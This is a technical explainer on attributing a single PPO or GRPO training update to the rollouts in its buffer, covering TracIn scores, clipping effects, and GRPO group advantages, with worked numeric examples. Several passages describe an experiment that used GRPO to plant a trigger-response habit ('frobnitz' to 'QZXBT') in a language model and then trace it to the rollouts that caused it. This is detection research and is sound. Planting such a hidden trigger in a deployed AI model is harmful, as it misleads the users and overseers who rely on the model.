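# Attributing a single PPO or GRPO training update to the rollouts in its buffer

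## What happens in one update round, and why attribution stops there

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model acts, a scoring rule or a second model grades the result, and an optimizer adjusts the parameters to make actions with good grades more likely. Engineers have long used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and now also use it to improve language models' reasoning or make them less likely to produce abusive text. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

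Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Most methods assume supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its data during training, so each example also affects which examples come later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed local attribution, which takes a single update of the model, treats the data behind that update as fixed, and estimates how much each piece of it contributed.

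### One round of training

The model being trained is called the "policy" because it assigns a probability to each possible action. An action is a motor command for a robot, or the next token (a word or part of one) for a language model. Training runs in rounds. In each round, the program collects data with the policy frozen, then updates the policy on that data.

FrozenLake is one of the smallest tasks that Hu and colleagues used. An agent has to walk across a four-by-four grid from start to goal without falling into a hole, and it earns a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. At the start of round $k$, the policy has parameters $\theta_k$. These stay fixed while the agent plays one episode after another until it has taken 2,048 steps. A complete episode is a rollout, and each step in it adds a record to the buffer with the state, the action, the reward, the log-probability that the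 policy gave to that action, a value estimate and an advantage. The optimizer then splits the 2,048 records into minibatches of 64 and takes one gradient step on each. It goes through the whole buffer ten times, which makes 320 gradient steps, and ends with parameters $\theta_{k+1}$. The next round starts from these parameters with an empty buffer. A full FrozenLake run has 50 rounds.

A round looks much the same for a language model. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) describes the usual PPO version. The policy receives a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each, and each complete response is one rollout. A reward model, a second network that scores text, grades every response. The program then subtracts from the grade a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of the original model. When Hu and colleagues trained a language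 model to be less toxic, each round used 256 prompt-and-response pairs and made four passes over them. They attributed each update to whole responses instead of single steps.

Raw reward is a poor guide to what the policy should do more of. A reward of 0.8 is bad news if the policy averages 0.9 on that prompt. Both algorithms therefore train on the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action or response did than the policy's average. PPO usually gets it from a value model $V$, which learns alongside the policy to predict future reward from the current state. For each step $t$ the program computes a surprise,

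$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the states before and after it, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later reward count for less. It then works backwards from the end of the rollout, adding up the surprises: $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast later surprises fade. All of this rests on the value model's predictions. If they are wrong, the advantages are wrong too, and the optimizer uses them regardless.

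The several passes over one buffer are the reason PPO exists. Ten passes on the same data can push the policy much too far, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. PPO maximizes

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_k}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

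The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ means the average over the records in the minibatch. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the probability that the current parameters $\theta$ give to the recorded action $a_t$ with the probability that the frozen policy gave it. It equals 1 when the round begins. The clip function cuts off any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. (In practice the full objective also has a term that trains the value model and sometimes a bonus for keeping the policy random.)

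When a record has a positive advantage, successive passes make its action more probable and raise the ratio. Once the ratio passes 1.2, the clipped term is constant, the minimum selects it, and the record's policy gradient is zero. With a negative advantage, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping only stops a record from pushing the ratio further in the direction its advantage favors. If other records have lowered a good action's ratio to 0.7, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient still pushes the ratio back up. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. With no restraint on the update, the average was −0.39 because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping matters for attribution because a record can sit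 in the buffer for all ten passes but move the policy in only the first few.

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps the clipping and does without the value model. For each prompt the policy samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives, the objective for one prompt is

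$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A_i\right) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability ratio for response $i$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage.

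Say there are 16 responses to a mathematics problem, with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) notes that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to the update unless the objective includes a KL penalty.

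### The leave-one-out effect

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 labelled emails, and somebody has labelled an ordinary invoice as spam. A new invoice arrives, and the filter gives it a 30 percent probability of being spam. Is the bad label to blame? The direct test is to train the filter again on the other 9,999 emails and show it the same invoice. If the probability now comes out at 24 percent, the leave-one-out effect of the mislabelled email is minus six percentage points. In symbols,

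$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta),$$

where $z$ is the example, $\theta$ the parameters after training on everything, $\theta_{-z}$ the parameters after training without $z$, and $f$ the target function, the measurable quantity one wants to explain. A negative value means that the example had been raising the target. Influence scores usually follow the opposite convention, so that a positive score marks an example that raised it.

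The quantity is simple to define but hard to measure, even for a spam filter. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), scoring every example takes one retraining per example, and the noise of retraining often outweighs the effect of a single deletion. This noise comes from randomness in training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes each measured output as an expected value plus an error from sources such as the random starting parameters and the random order of the data. The filter might score that invoice at 27 percent on one run and 33 percent on the next with the same 10,000 emails. Estimates that take less compute are also affected, and *f-INE* (2025) describes current methods as extremely sensitive to the choice of seed, the number that starts the random generator.

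The usual remedy is to average over many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the leave-one-out effects of 50 examples on GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing from each. Within a seed, every model had the same starting parameters and data order, which kept at least those two sources of noise out of the comparison.

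In supervised learning, the average leave-one-out effect seems to be a definite quantity, though measuring it can take many training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network learned from a standard dataset about concrete. Its outputs varied so much from run to run that the results for different deletions nearly coincided, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. The predicted and measured means agreed rather well once the experimenters averaged over a very large number of seeds.

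### What changes when the policy makes its own data

If we delete a record from round 3 of a FrozenLake run, such as a step right towards the goal with a positive advantage, round 3 ends with slightly different parameters, and the policy gives that step a slightly lower probability. In the spam case, deleting one email leaves the other 9,999 unchanged, but here the program uses the altered policy to collect round 4. At some point the agent goes down where it had gone right, and it visits different squares for the rest of that episode. Training on the changed round 4 buffer produces a different policy, which the program then uses to collect round 5. By round 50 the original and altered runs may have very little data in common.

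*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) names the two ways the deleted record affects training. In the optimization effect, which also occurs in supervised learning, deleting the record changes one gradient step, so every later step starts from slightly different parameters and the final parameters differ. In the sampling effect, the changed policy generates different rollouts, which become the data for later updates.

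A thought experiment separates the optimization effect from the sampling effect. Suppose we repeat the run without the record but feed it the original buffers for rounds 4 to 50. The resulting change in the final policy is the optimization effect. If we then repeat the run, still without the record, and let the changed policy collect its own data, the further change is the sampling effect. Liu and colleagues caution that the two are generally entangled in a real run, because new data change the later parameters, which change the data collected after that.

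The sampling effect is a shift in future data caused by the deletion itself, so it should not be treated as noise. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that when learners affect their own data stream, the change in the stream is part of what one is trying to estimate. Averaging over seeds removes the variation from random starting parameters and shuffled data, but it leaves the sampling effect in place and measures it more precisely.

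So the whole-run counterfactual is well defined. One deletes the record, reruns everything after it with fresh sampling, and compares the final policies. But this is hard to compute. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason through GRPO alone, for 10,400 gradient steps on 512 responses each. That is about 5.3 million responses, each of which would need its own retraining. Each retraining also takes more compute than in supervised learning, because the policy has to generate the later responses again before the optimizer can use them.

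Noise is at least as bad a problem. Nautiyal used GRPO to strengthen a planted habit in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which was answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Three runs with identical settings and different seeds produced the habit on 100, 40 and 70 percent of 20 test prompts. That spread would hide the effect of any single rollout, but the effect of a large group can still be visible. In a closely matched earlier experiment, Nautiyal retrained without any of the rollouts that had earned the planted bonus, and the habit dropped by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds, while deleting equally many random rollouts changed nothing. Whole-run retraining can therefore confirm a large cause that the experimenter planted, but it can't rank a few thousand rollouts individually.

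Attribution methods for supervised learning often replace retraining with calculus. They differentiate the loss with respect to the parameters and follow a small change from one gradient step to the next. This works within a round, but between rounds the policy generates new responses by sampling tokens at random. Suppose it gives one token a probability of 51 percent and another 49, and a small parameter change lowers the 51 to 50.9. The draw nearly always comes out the same, but occasionally it picks the other token and the response becomes entirely different. An ordinary gradient can't be carried through this sampling step. One can differentiate the probability of the draw instead, and Liu and colleagues base their estimator for several rounds on this. Hu and colleagues considered computing scores over the whole run while ignoring the effect of sampling, but rejected the idea because they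 argued, without measuring it, that the errors might compound exponentially from round to round.

### The local question

They instead avoided the difficulty by narrowing the question to a single round $k$. They took as given the starting parameters $\theta_k$ and the buffer $B_k$, with every action, reward, log-probability and advantage exactly as the program stored them. The optimizer moved the parameters to $\theta_{k+1}$, which changed the target function by $f(\theta_{k+1}) - f(\theta_k)$. The goal of local attribution is to determine how much each record or rollout in $B_k$ contributed to that change. In their conference slides, Hu and colleagues pose this as the question of which experience most helps or harms the agent at its current stage of training.

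Attribution within round $k$ uses no data from round $k+1$, so the sampling effect is zero by construction. Only the optimization effect remains, over a fixed dataset and, in the FrozenLake case, at most a few hundred gradient steps. This is a small problem similar to supervised learning, so methods from supervised learning apply. Hu and colleagues adapted one of them, TracIn, which scores an example by how well its gradients align with the gradient of the target. It also becomes practical to test the effect of some records experimentally by restoring $\theta_k$, removing those records from the buffer, repeating the 320 steps and measuring how the target changes.

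They developed this for PPO and left GRPO to future work, expecting the approach to carry over wherever each training unit has a well-defined gradient of its own. That condition is less straightforward in GRPO, because a response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Suppose we delete the right answer from the group with one right answer out of sixteen. If we keep the stored advantages, the update still pushes the policy gently away from the other fifteen responses. If we recompute the advantages, they are all zero because all fifteen rewards are zero, and the group has no effect on the policy beyond any KL penalty. Holding the buffer fixed in the sense above means keeping the stored advantages. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the policy had never produced the deleted response.

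The local approach can't answer the question most people start with, which is whether the finished model would behave differently if a given rollout had never happened. Suppose that in a FrozenLake rollout in round 3, the agent steps onto a new square and then falls into a hole. The rollout's score for that round may be near zero or negative. But if the update makes the agent a little more likely to visit that square, and in round 5 it reaches the goal from there, the rollout may have mattered more than anything else in the buffer, and no score computed in round 3 can reflect that. Liu and colleagues report real cases of this kind in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, where records that look harmful within one round turn out to be beneficial over several. Hu and colleagues say that their own scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, partly because of TracIn but mostly because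 the data and the policy depend on each other, which they leave as an open problem.

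## Scoring each rollout's contribution to the update

The scores have to divide the round's change in the target function among the records in the buffer. In FrozenLake that change builds up over 320 gradient steps, and each record takes part in ten of them. TracIn deals with the steps one at a time. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for supervised learning, to find which training examples lowered or raised a model's error on a chosen test example.

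### From one gradient step to a score

Let $\theta_{k,j}$ stand for the parameters after $j$ gradient steps of round $k$, so that $\theta_{k,0}$ is $\theta_k$ and, in FrozenLake, $\theta_{k,320}$ is $\theta_{k+1}$. The next step uses a minibatch $M_j$ of $b$ records (64 in FrozenLake) and a learning rate $\eta$, which sets how far the parameters move. Each record $i$ has its own term $L_i(\theta)$ in the PPO objective. Its gradient $\nabla L_i$ is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which $L_i$ rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, averages these gradients over the minibatch and moves the parameters along the average:

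$$\theta_{k,j+1} = \theta_{k,j} + \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in M_j}\nabla L_i(\theta_{k,j}).$$

The sign is a plus because PPO maximizes its objective. A first-order Taylor expansion then treats the target function as a straight line over this short move:

$$f(\theta_{k,j+1}) - f(\theta_{k,j}) \approx \nabla f(\theta_{k,j})\cdot(\theta_{k,j+1}-\theta_{k,j}) = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in M_j}\nabla f(\theta_{k,j})\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta_{k,j}).$$

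The dot denotes an inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The inner product is positive when the record pushes the parameters in a direction that also raises the target.

The right-hand side has one term per record, so the division is obvious. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the exact change in $f$ over a minibatch has no such natural division among its members. The straight-line approximation creates one. Adding up a record's terms over all the steps that used it gives its influence score for the round:

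$$I_i = \sum_{j:\,i\in M_j}\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla f(\theta_{k,j})\cdot\nabla L_i(\theta_{k,j}).$$

The scores of all the records sum approximately to $f(\theta_{k+1})-f(\theta_k)$, the change that the local question is about. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the length of the steps. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change at each step for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using 100 test images.

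Hu and colleagues replace the supervised loss with the PPO objective, restrict the sum to the steps of one round, and omit the factor $\eta/b$. If the learning rate and batch size are constant, omitting the factor doesn't change the rankings, but the scores no longer add up to the change in $f$. In practice the factor isn't quite constant, because their PPO settings cap the length of each minibatch gradient at 0.5. A minibatch whose gradient exceeds this cap takes a smaller step, and the scores don't include that reduction.

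The optimizer is a bigger problem. On BipedalWalker and the language model, Hu and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by a running average of past squared gradients and carries over momentum from earlier steps. An Adam step is not a plain sum of one term per record, but Hu and colleagues scored it as if SGD had made it. Pruthi and colleagues had warned that the formula should change with the optimizer. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) develops a version for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, to remedy the largest error it traces to the training configuration.

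Signs are easy to confuse because training code usually minimizes a loss, which is the objective with a minus sign. In the formula above, the optimizer raises $L_i$, and a positive score means that the record raised the target. Pruthi and colleagues take both gradients from losses, so the two minus signs cancel and a positive score marks an example that reduced the test loss. Shu and colleagues also use two losses, one for the response under PPO and one for a set of human-preferred solutions. Liu and colleagues combine a training loss with a target that they want to raise, so their local score begins with a minus sign. Code that takes exactly one of the two gradients from a loss and omits the minus sign ranks the records in reverse order.

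A positive score can also indicate an undesirable effect. If the target is the log-probability of an insult, the highest-scoring records are the ones that made the insult more likely.

### The exact effect that the score approximates

Fixing the buffer gives the leave-one-out effect a precise meaning, with no averaging over seeds. Restore $\theta_k$, along with the optimizer's internal state if it has one. Then run the same minibatches in the same order with the same seed, but set record $i$'s term to zero wherever it occurs. The rerun ends at parameters $\theta_{k+1}^{-i}$, and

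$$f(\theta_{k+1}) - f(\theta_{k+1}^{-i})$$

is the record's exact effect on the round. This is the leave-one-out effect with its sign reversed, so that it matches the sign of the score. It is a single number, and repeating the experiment gives the same answer apart from rounding differences on parallel hardware.

The definition leaves some details open, and two groups that settle them differently will measure different effects for the same record. When one record is missing from a minibatch of 64, dividing by 64 leaves the other records' contributions unchanged, while dividing by 63 makes each slightly larger. Many PPO programs also end a round of optimization early. Shu and colleagues describe the usual rule, which stops the round once the policy's average distance from the policy that collected the data passes a set limit. Deleting a record can change when that happens, so the experimenter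 has to decide whether the rerun should take the original number of steps.

The score and the exact effect differ even when every step is small. Suppose we remove one use of a record, at step $l$. Every later step then starts from slightly different parameters, and the other records' gradients are slightly different there. Liu and colleagues work out this propagation. To first order, the effect of that one use on the target at the end of the round is

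$$\nabla f(\theta_{k+1})^{\top}\left[\prod_{j>l}\left(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j\right)\right]\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla L_i(\theta_{k,l}),$$

where the product runs over the round's later steps, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $H_j$ adds up the second derivatives of the minibatch's losses. Each factor shrinks or stretches the original push according to the curvature at that step. TracIn replaces all the factors with $I$ and takes the target's gradient at step $l$ instead of at the end. The two agree when the learning rate is so small, or the remaining steps so few, that neither the factors nor the target's gradient change much.

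Pruthi and colleagues defend this difference. Their method, TracIn, explains the change between the start and end of training, and they argue that deleting one example is a worse test when the data contain copies. If a buffer holds five identical records, deleting one may change almost nothing because the other four have the same effect, yet the five together may be responsible for the whole change. TracIn gives each copy a share. That is reasonable for explaining where an update came from, but poor for predicting what will happen if a record is deleted.

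The oldest gradient-based method, the influence function, approximates deletion directly, but it rests on an assumption that a PPO round doesn't meet. It starts from parameters $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss $\ell$ over $n$ examples, where the average gradient is zero. If example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves. Keeping the gradient at zero requires a shift of $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Deleting the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the target changes by roughly

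$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

*Under the Influence* (2026) states in its derivation that $\theta^*$ must be a true minimum of the training loss. A PPO round stops after a set number of passes, generally at a point where the average gradient isn't zero. This is deliberate, since the data describe the policy at $\theta_k$ and become less relevant as the parameters move away. Clipping can also leave the Hessian without an inverse if enough records are beyond their clipping limits, because the objective of each such record is constant and its second derivatives are zero.

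Pruthi and colleagues made a milder version of this complaint about ordinary deep learning, where training rarely converges precisely. TracIn doesn't require the parameters to be at a minimum. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, explains that TracIn keeps the training set unchanged and follows the parameters from one iteration to the next. The survey adds that the ideal form of TracIn assumes one example per step and SGD without momentum, which is unrealistic.

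### Four records, worked through

At the first step of a round, the gradient of a record is simple. Every probability ratio $\rho_i$ is still 1, so clipping has no effect. The gradient of the ratio is $\rho_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$, so

$$\nabla L_i(\theta_k)=\hat A_i\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_k}(a_i\mid s_i).$$

A record's first contribution to its score is its advantage times a measure of how closely raising the probability of its action is tied to raising the target. An advantage with the wrong sign reverses the contribution's sign.

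Suppose a policy has one state, two actions, $a$ and $b$, and two parameters, one score (a "logit") per action. The action with the larger logit is more probable. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. $\log\pi(a)$ rises fastest when the logits move in the direction $(0.5,-0.5)$, and $\log\pi(b)$ rises fastest in the direction $(-0.5,0.5)$. The buffer holds two records of $a$, each with advantage $+1$, followed by two of $b$, with advantages $-1$ and $+2$. The true advantages are $+1$ for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$, so the value model's error has given the last record a badly wrong advantage.

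The target is $\log\pi(a)$, and the optimizer takes one step on all four records with a learning rate of 1. Each record's exact effect in the table comes from repeating the step without that record, still dividing by 4.

| Record | Gradient | Score | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $+1$ | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| $a$, $+1$ | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| $b$, $-1$ | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 | 0.117 |
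| $b$, $+2$ (misjudged) | (−1, 1) | −0.25 | −0.189 |

With all four records, the step moves the logits to $(0.125,-0.125)$ and the probability of $a$ to 0.562. Without the last record, the probability would have risen to 0.679. The score has the right sign and order of magnitude, but it overstates the harm by about a third because it is a linear approximation, and $\log\pi(a)$ flattens out as $a$ becomes more probable. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted effect is −0.025 and the exact effect is −0.0244. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* identifies the learning rate and the number of steps as the two factors that govern this kind of error. Its experiments all used supervised learning, and it leaves open whether the same patterns hold in reinforcement learning.

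The scores in the table add up to 0.125, close to the actual change of 0.117 in $\log\pi(a)$. The exact effects add up to 0.163 because removing any one of the three correct records makes the remaining gradients cancel. The policy then doesn't move, so each of the three gets credit for the whole change. The divisor also matters a good deal in a batch this small. If the rerun without the misjudged record divides by 3, the record's effect is −0.263 instead of −0.189.

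One can also use the buffer's mean gradient as the target direction, instead of the gradient of a particular action's log-probability. Here the mean is $(0.125,-0.125)$, and its inner products with the four gradients are 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 and −0.25. These equal the scores in the table only because this mean happens to be a quarter of the gradient of $\log\pi(a)$. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a score of this form in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, assuming that most of a batch points in a useful direction. They note that each gradient is included in the mean used to score it. For the misjudged record, its own gradient adds 0.5 to the score, and the other three subtract 0.75.

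If the misjudged record's advantage were $+4$ instead of $+2$, it would dominate the mean. It would score $+0.5$, and the three correct records would score −0.125 each. Jia and colleagues call this self-protection and offer a variant that compares each gradient with the average of the others. That variant rightly gives the misjudged record −2, but it also gives the correct ones −0.33 because the outlier still dominates the average they are compared with.

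The table covers only the policy term of the PPO loss. Shu and colleagues also include the value-model term and the entropy bonus when they score a response, while Jia and colleagues score PPO data on the policy term alone. For a target such as $\log\pi(a)$, the value term matters only if the value model and the policy share parameters, as they do in Jia and colleagues' PPO network. Training the value model then also shifts the policy a little, which a policy-only score doesn't measure. When Jia and colleagues remove a trajectory with a negative score, they remove it from the whole loss, so the value model doesn't train on it either.

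### What clipping does after the first step

Suppose we take a second step on the same four records at a learning rate of 1. Before this step, the ratio is 1.12 for action $a$ and 0.88 for action $b$, both inside the clipping limits. The step raises the probability of $a$ from 0.562 to 0.622, which moves the ratios to 1.24 and 0.76. All three correct records are then past their clipping limits, so their gradients are zero.

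Only the misjudged record still changes the policy, because its ratio has moved against its advantage. In the third step it lowers the probability of $a$ back to 0.506. Summed over the three steps, each correct record scores 0.233 and the misjudged one scores −0.644. In magnitude, the misjudged record's score was twice that of a correct record after one step and is nearly three times as large after three.

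The steps in this example are unrealistically long, but the mechanism is general. When a buffer as a whole moves the policy in some direction, the records that push in that direction reach their clipping limits and stop contributing gradient, while the records that push against it keep their gradients. Later passes therefore give more weight to the opposing records. Some of these are errors like the one here, and others may be the only correct records in a bad buffer.

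Records that stay active also change in weight, since their gradient at a later step is $\rho_i\hat A_i\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$. Clipping sets no upper limit on the ratio $\rho_i$ when the advantage is negative. If the ratio reaches 3, the record's advantage has three times its initial weight. A score summed over all the steps includes these changes. A score computed only at the initial parameters takes less compute but omits them.

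Clipping also widens the gap between a score and the effect of deletion. Suppose we train on the same buffer with a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 steps. The probability of $a$ climbs to about 0.6, where its ratio reaches 1.2 and clipping removes the gradients of the other three records. It then stays near 0.6, because whenever the misjudged record pushes it down a little, those gradients return and push it back up. The misjudged record collects a negative contribution at every step, so its score ends up at about −2. If we delete that record, the probability of $a$ climbs to just over 0.6 and clipping stops it there, so the log-probability differs by no more than about 0.05. The score is an accurate total of the record's contributions over the 100 steps, but a very poor estimate of the effect of deleting it.

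A derivative can't show in advance that clipping will stop a record's contribution. The record has a full gradient at a ratio of 1.199 and none at 1.201. For this reason, Liu and colleagues used a version of PPO that smoothly penalizes distance from the old policy instead of clipping. Local scores for ordinary PPO can't avoid this problem, which probably does the least damage when steps are short and few records are near their limits.

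### Removing one response from a GRPO group

So far, we have deleted records without changing the other records' advantages. In GRPO, removing a response can mean either keeping the stored advantages of the other responses in its group or recomputing them without it. For example, a group of four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 has a mean reward of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433.

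| Group | Advantage of the success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| All four responses | 1.73 | −0.58 (three) |
| Success removed, siblings fixed | none | −0.58 (three) |
| Success removed, recomputed | none | 0 (three) |
| One failure removed, siblings fixed | 1.73 | −0.58 (two) |
| One failure removed, recomputed | 1.41 | −0.71 (two) |

If the advantages are recomputed without the success, its exact effect is the whole group's effect on the policy, including the pushes away from the three failures, which exist only because one response succeeded. Holding the siblings' advantages fixed credits the success with only its own gradient.

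The TracIn score corresponds to fixed siblings, because it multiplies each response's stored advantage by that response's own gradient. At the start of the round, though, it takes very little work to get the other version. Let $s_i$ be the inner product of the target's gradient with the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, before multiplying by any advantage. The group's predicted effect on the target is proportional to

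$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i s_i.$$

After a removal, one recomputes the advantages from the remaining rewards and puts them into the same sum. This takes arithmetic on $G$ rewards and no new gradients.

Suppose $s_i$ is 1 for the success and 0.2 for each failure, perhaps because the failed answers share much of their wording with the right one. The group's total is 0.346. The success scores 0.433 with its siblings' advantages fixed and 0.346 with them recomputed, a fairly small difference. A failure scores −0.029 with its siblings' advantages fixed. With them recomputed, it scores −0.031 if the smaller group divides by 3 and $+0.064$ if it still divides by 4, so the divisor determines whether the failure counts as helping or hurting. Including the failure makes the success rarer and raises its advantage from 1.41 to 1.73, but if the divisor changes with group size, it also lowers each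 response's weight in the average from 1/3 to 1/4. Reports of GRPO scores should state whether siblings' advantages are recomputed and which divisor is used.

Jia and colleagues compute the advantages before they filter anything and don't recompute them afterwards, so they hold the siblings fixed. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, they divide by the sample standard deviation plus 0.0001. Using the sample standard deviation gives this group advantages of about 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 1.73 and −0.58. Adding 0.0001 prevents dividing zero by zero when all the rewards are equal.

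In some variants of GRPO, the responses depend on each other even more. *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by how much the policy's prediction shifts when a correct sibling response is included in the prompt. Deleting a correct response can then change its siblings' token weights as well as their advantages.

The right meaning of removal depends on the question. Keeping the sibling responses' advantages fixed suits the question of where this update came from, and it matches what a filter does when it drops a response after the advantages are computed. Recomputing the advantages suits the question of what the round would have looked like if the policy had produced one fewer response. Testing what would have happened with a different response in that slot would require new sampling.

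PPO also has couplings, though they are less conspicuous. The advantage of a step includes the surprises at later steps of the same rollout. With the settings of Hu and colleagues ($\gamma=0.99$, $\lambda=0.95$), each step back multiplies a surprise's contribution by about 0.94. On the shortest path through FrozenLake, which takes six moves, the advantage of the first move includes about 74 percent of the surprise at the goal. If we delete the final record but keep the stored advantages, the update still trains the earlier moves on that record's reward.

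The value model also connects records, but mostly across rounds. The program computes the advantages in round $k$ before the value model trains on buffer $k$, so deleting a whole rollout leaves the raw advantages of the other rollouts unchanged. The deletion affects the advantages in round $k+1$ by changing the value model's training, but a local score doesn't cover that effect.

Normalization makes each record's advantage depend on the other records in its round. Many PPO programs, including the one Jia and colleagues used, rescale the advantages in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Applied to the four records above, this turns advantages of 1, 1, −1 and 2 into 0.23, 0.23, −1.61 and 1.15. If we drop the misjudged record and normalize again, the other three become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The misjudged record therefore also did indirect harm, because it made the good action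 $a$ look nearly average and cut the weight of the two correct $a$ records to about a third. A score that uses the stored advantages leaves out this indirect harm.

### Records, segments, responses and groups

The score formula works for any unit with its own gradient, but what we can learn from the scores depends on the unit. For the control tasks, Hu and colleagues score single records, because a record is the smallest unit PPO trains on. These scores can identify one bad move in a successful episode. Liu and colleagues score each use of a record in a minibatch separately, so a FrozenLake record would have ten scores. The sum of these is the record's score for the round.

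The scores of a rollout's records also add up to a score for the rollout, as long as the advantages stay at their stored values. The exact effects of deletion don't add up, as the four-record example showed. The drawback of using records as the unit is that deleting one leaves its reward in the advantages of earlier moves.

Deleting a whole rollout solves that problem because it also removes every step whose advantage included the reward. Jia and colleagues do nearly this for PPO. They split the data at the end of each episode and at the edge of the buffer, so a segment may be only part of an episode, and they give each segment one score. They use the gradient averaged over the segment's steps, so a segment of 100 steps counts as much as one of six. The optimizer gives each step the same weight, so the longer segment has far more weight in the update. Estimating a segment's contribution would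 therefore require multiplying its score by its number of steps. Jia and colleagues filter by the sign of the score, so this multiplication wouldn't change any filtering decision for a given target direction. But their target direction is itself an average over segments, which gives steps in short episodes more influence on it than steps in long ones.

With language models, the usual unit is the complete response, which Shu and colleagues use for PPO and Jia and colleagues for GRPO. This is a natural choice because a person can read and judge a response, and in GRPO all its tokens share one advantage. But tokens don't all matter equally. Shan and colleagues argue that much of GRPO's gradient comes from routine tokens and that the steps where the reasoning is decided get too little credit. The form of GRPO they use also divides each response's total by its length, so a token in a 1,000-token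 answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer.

A whole-response score has the same weakness. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted "QZXBT" tokens with a target built from places where the model had actually produced them. The cosine similarity was positive on all three seeds, at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 (1 would be a perfect match). The direction was lost in the gradient of the whole response, where those few tokens were a small part of a long text. For a behaviour that consists of a particular word or a single decisive step, scoring individual tokens is probably worthwhile, even if the results are then reported by response.

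The unit can also be too large. Nautiyal first stored one gradient per training step and gave it to every rollout in that step. In the early window where some rollouts had earned the planted bonus, 43 to 47 percent of the rollouts at the top of a random ranking were true cases, depending on the seed. Averaging over each step gave its rollouts identical scores, with or without the bonus, so no estimator could tell them apart, and even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 55 to 58 percent.

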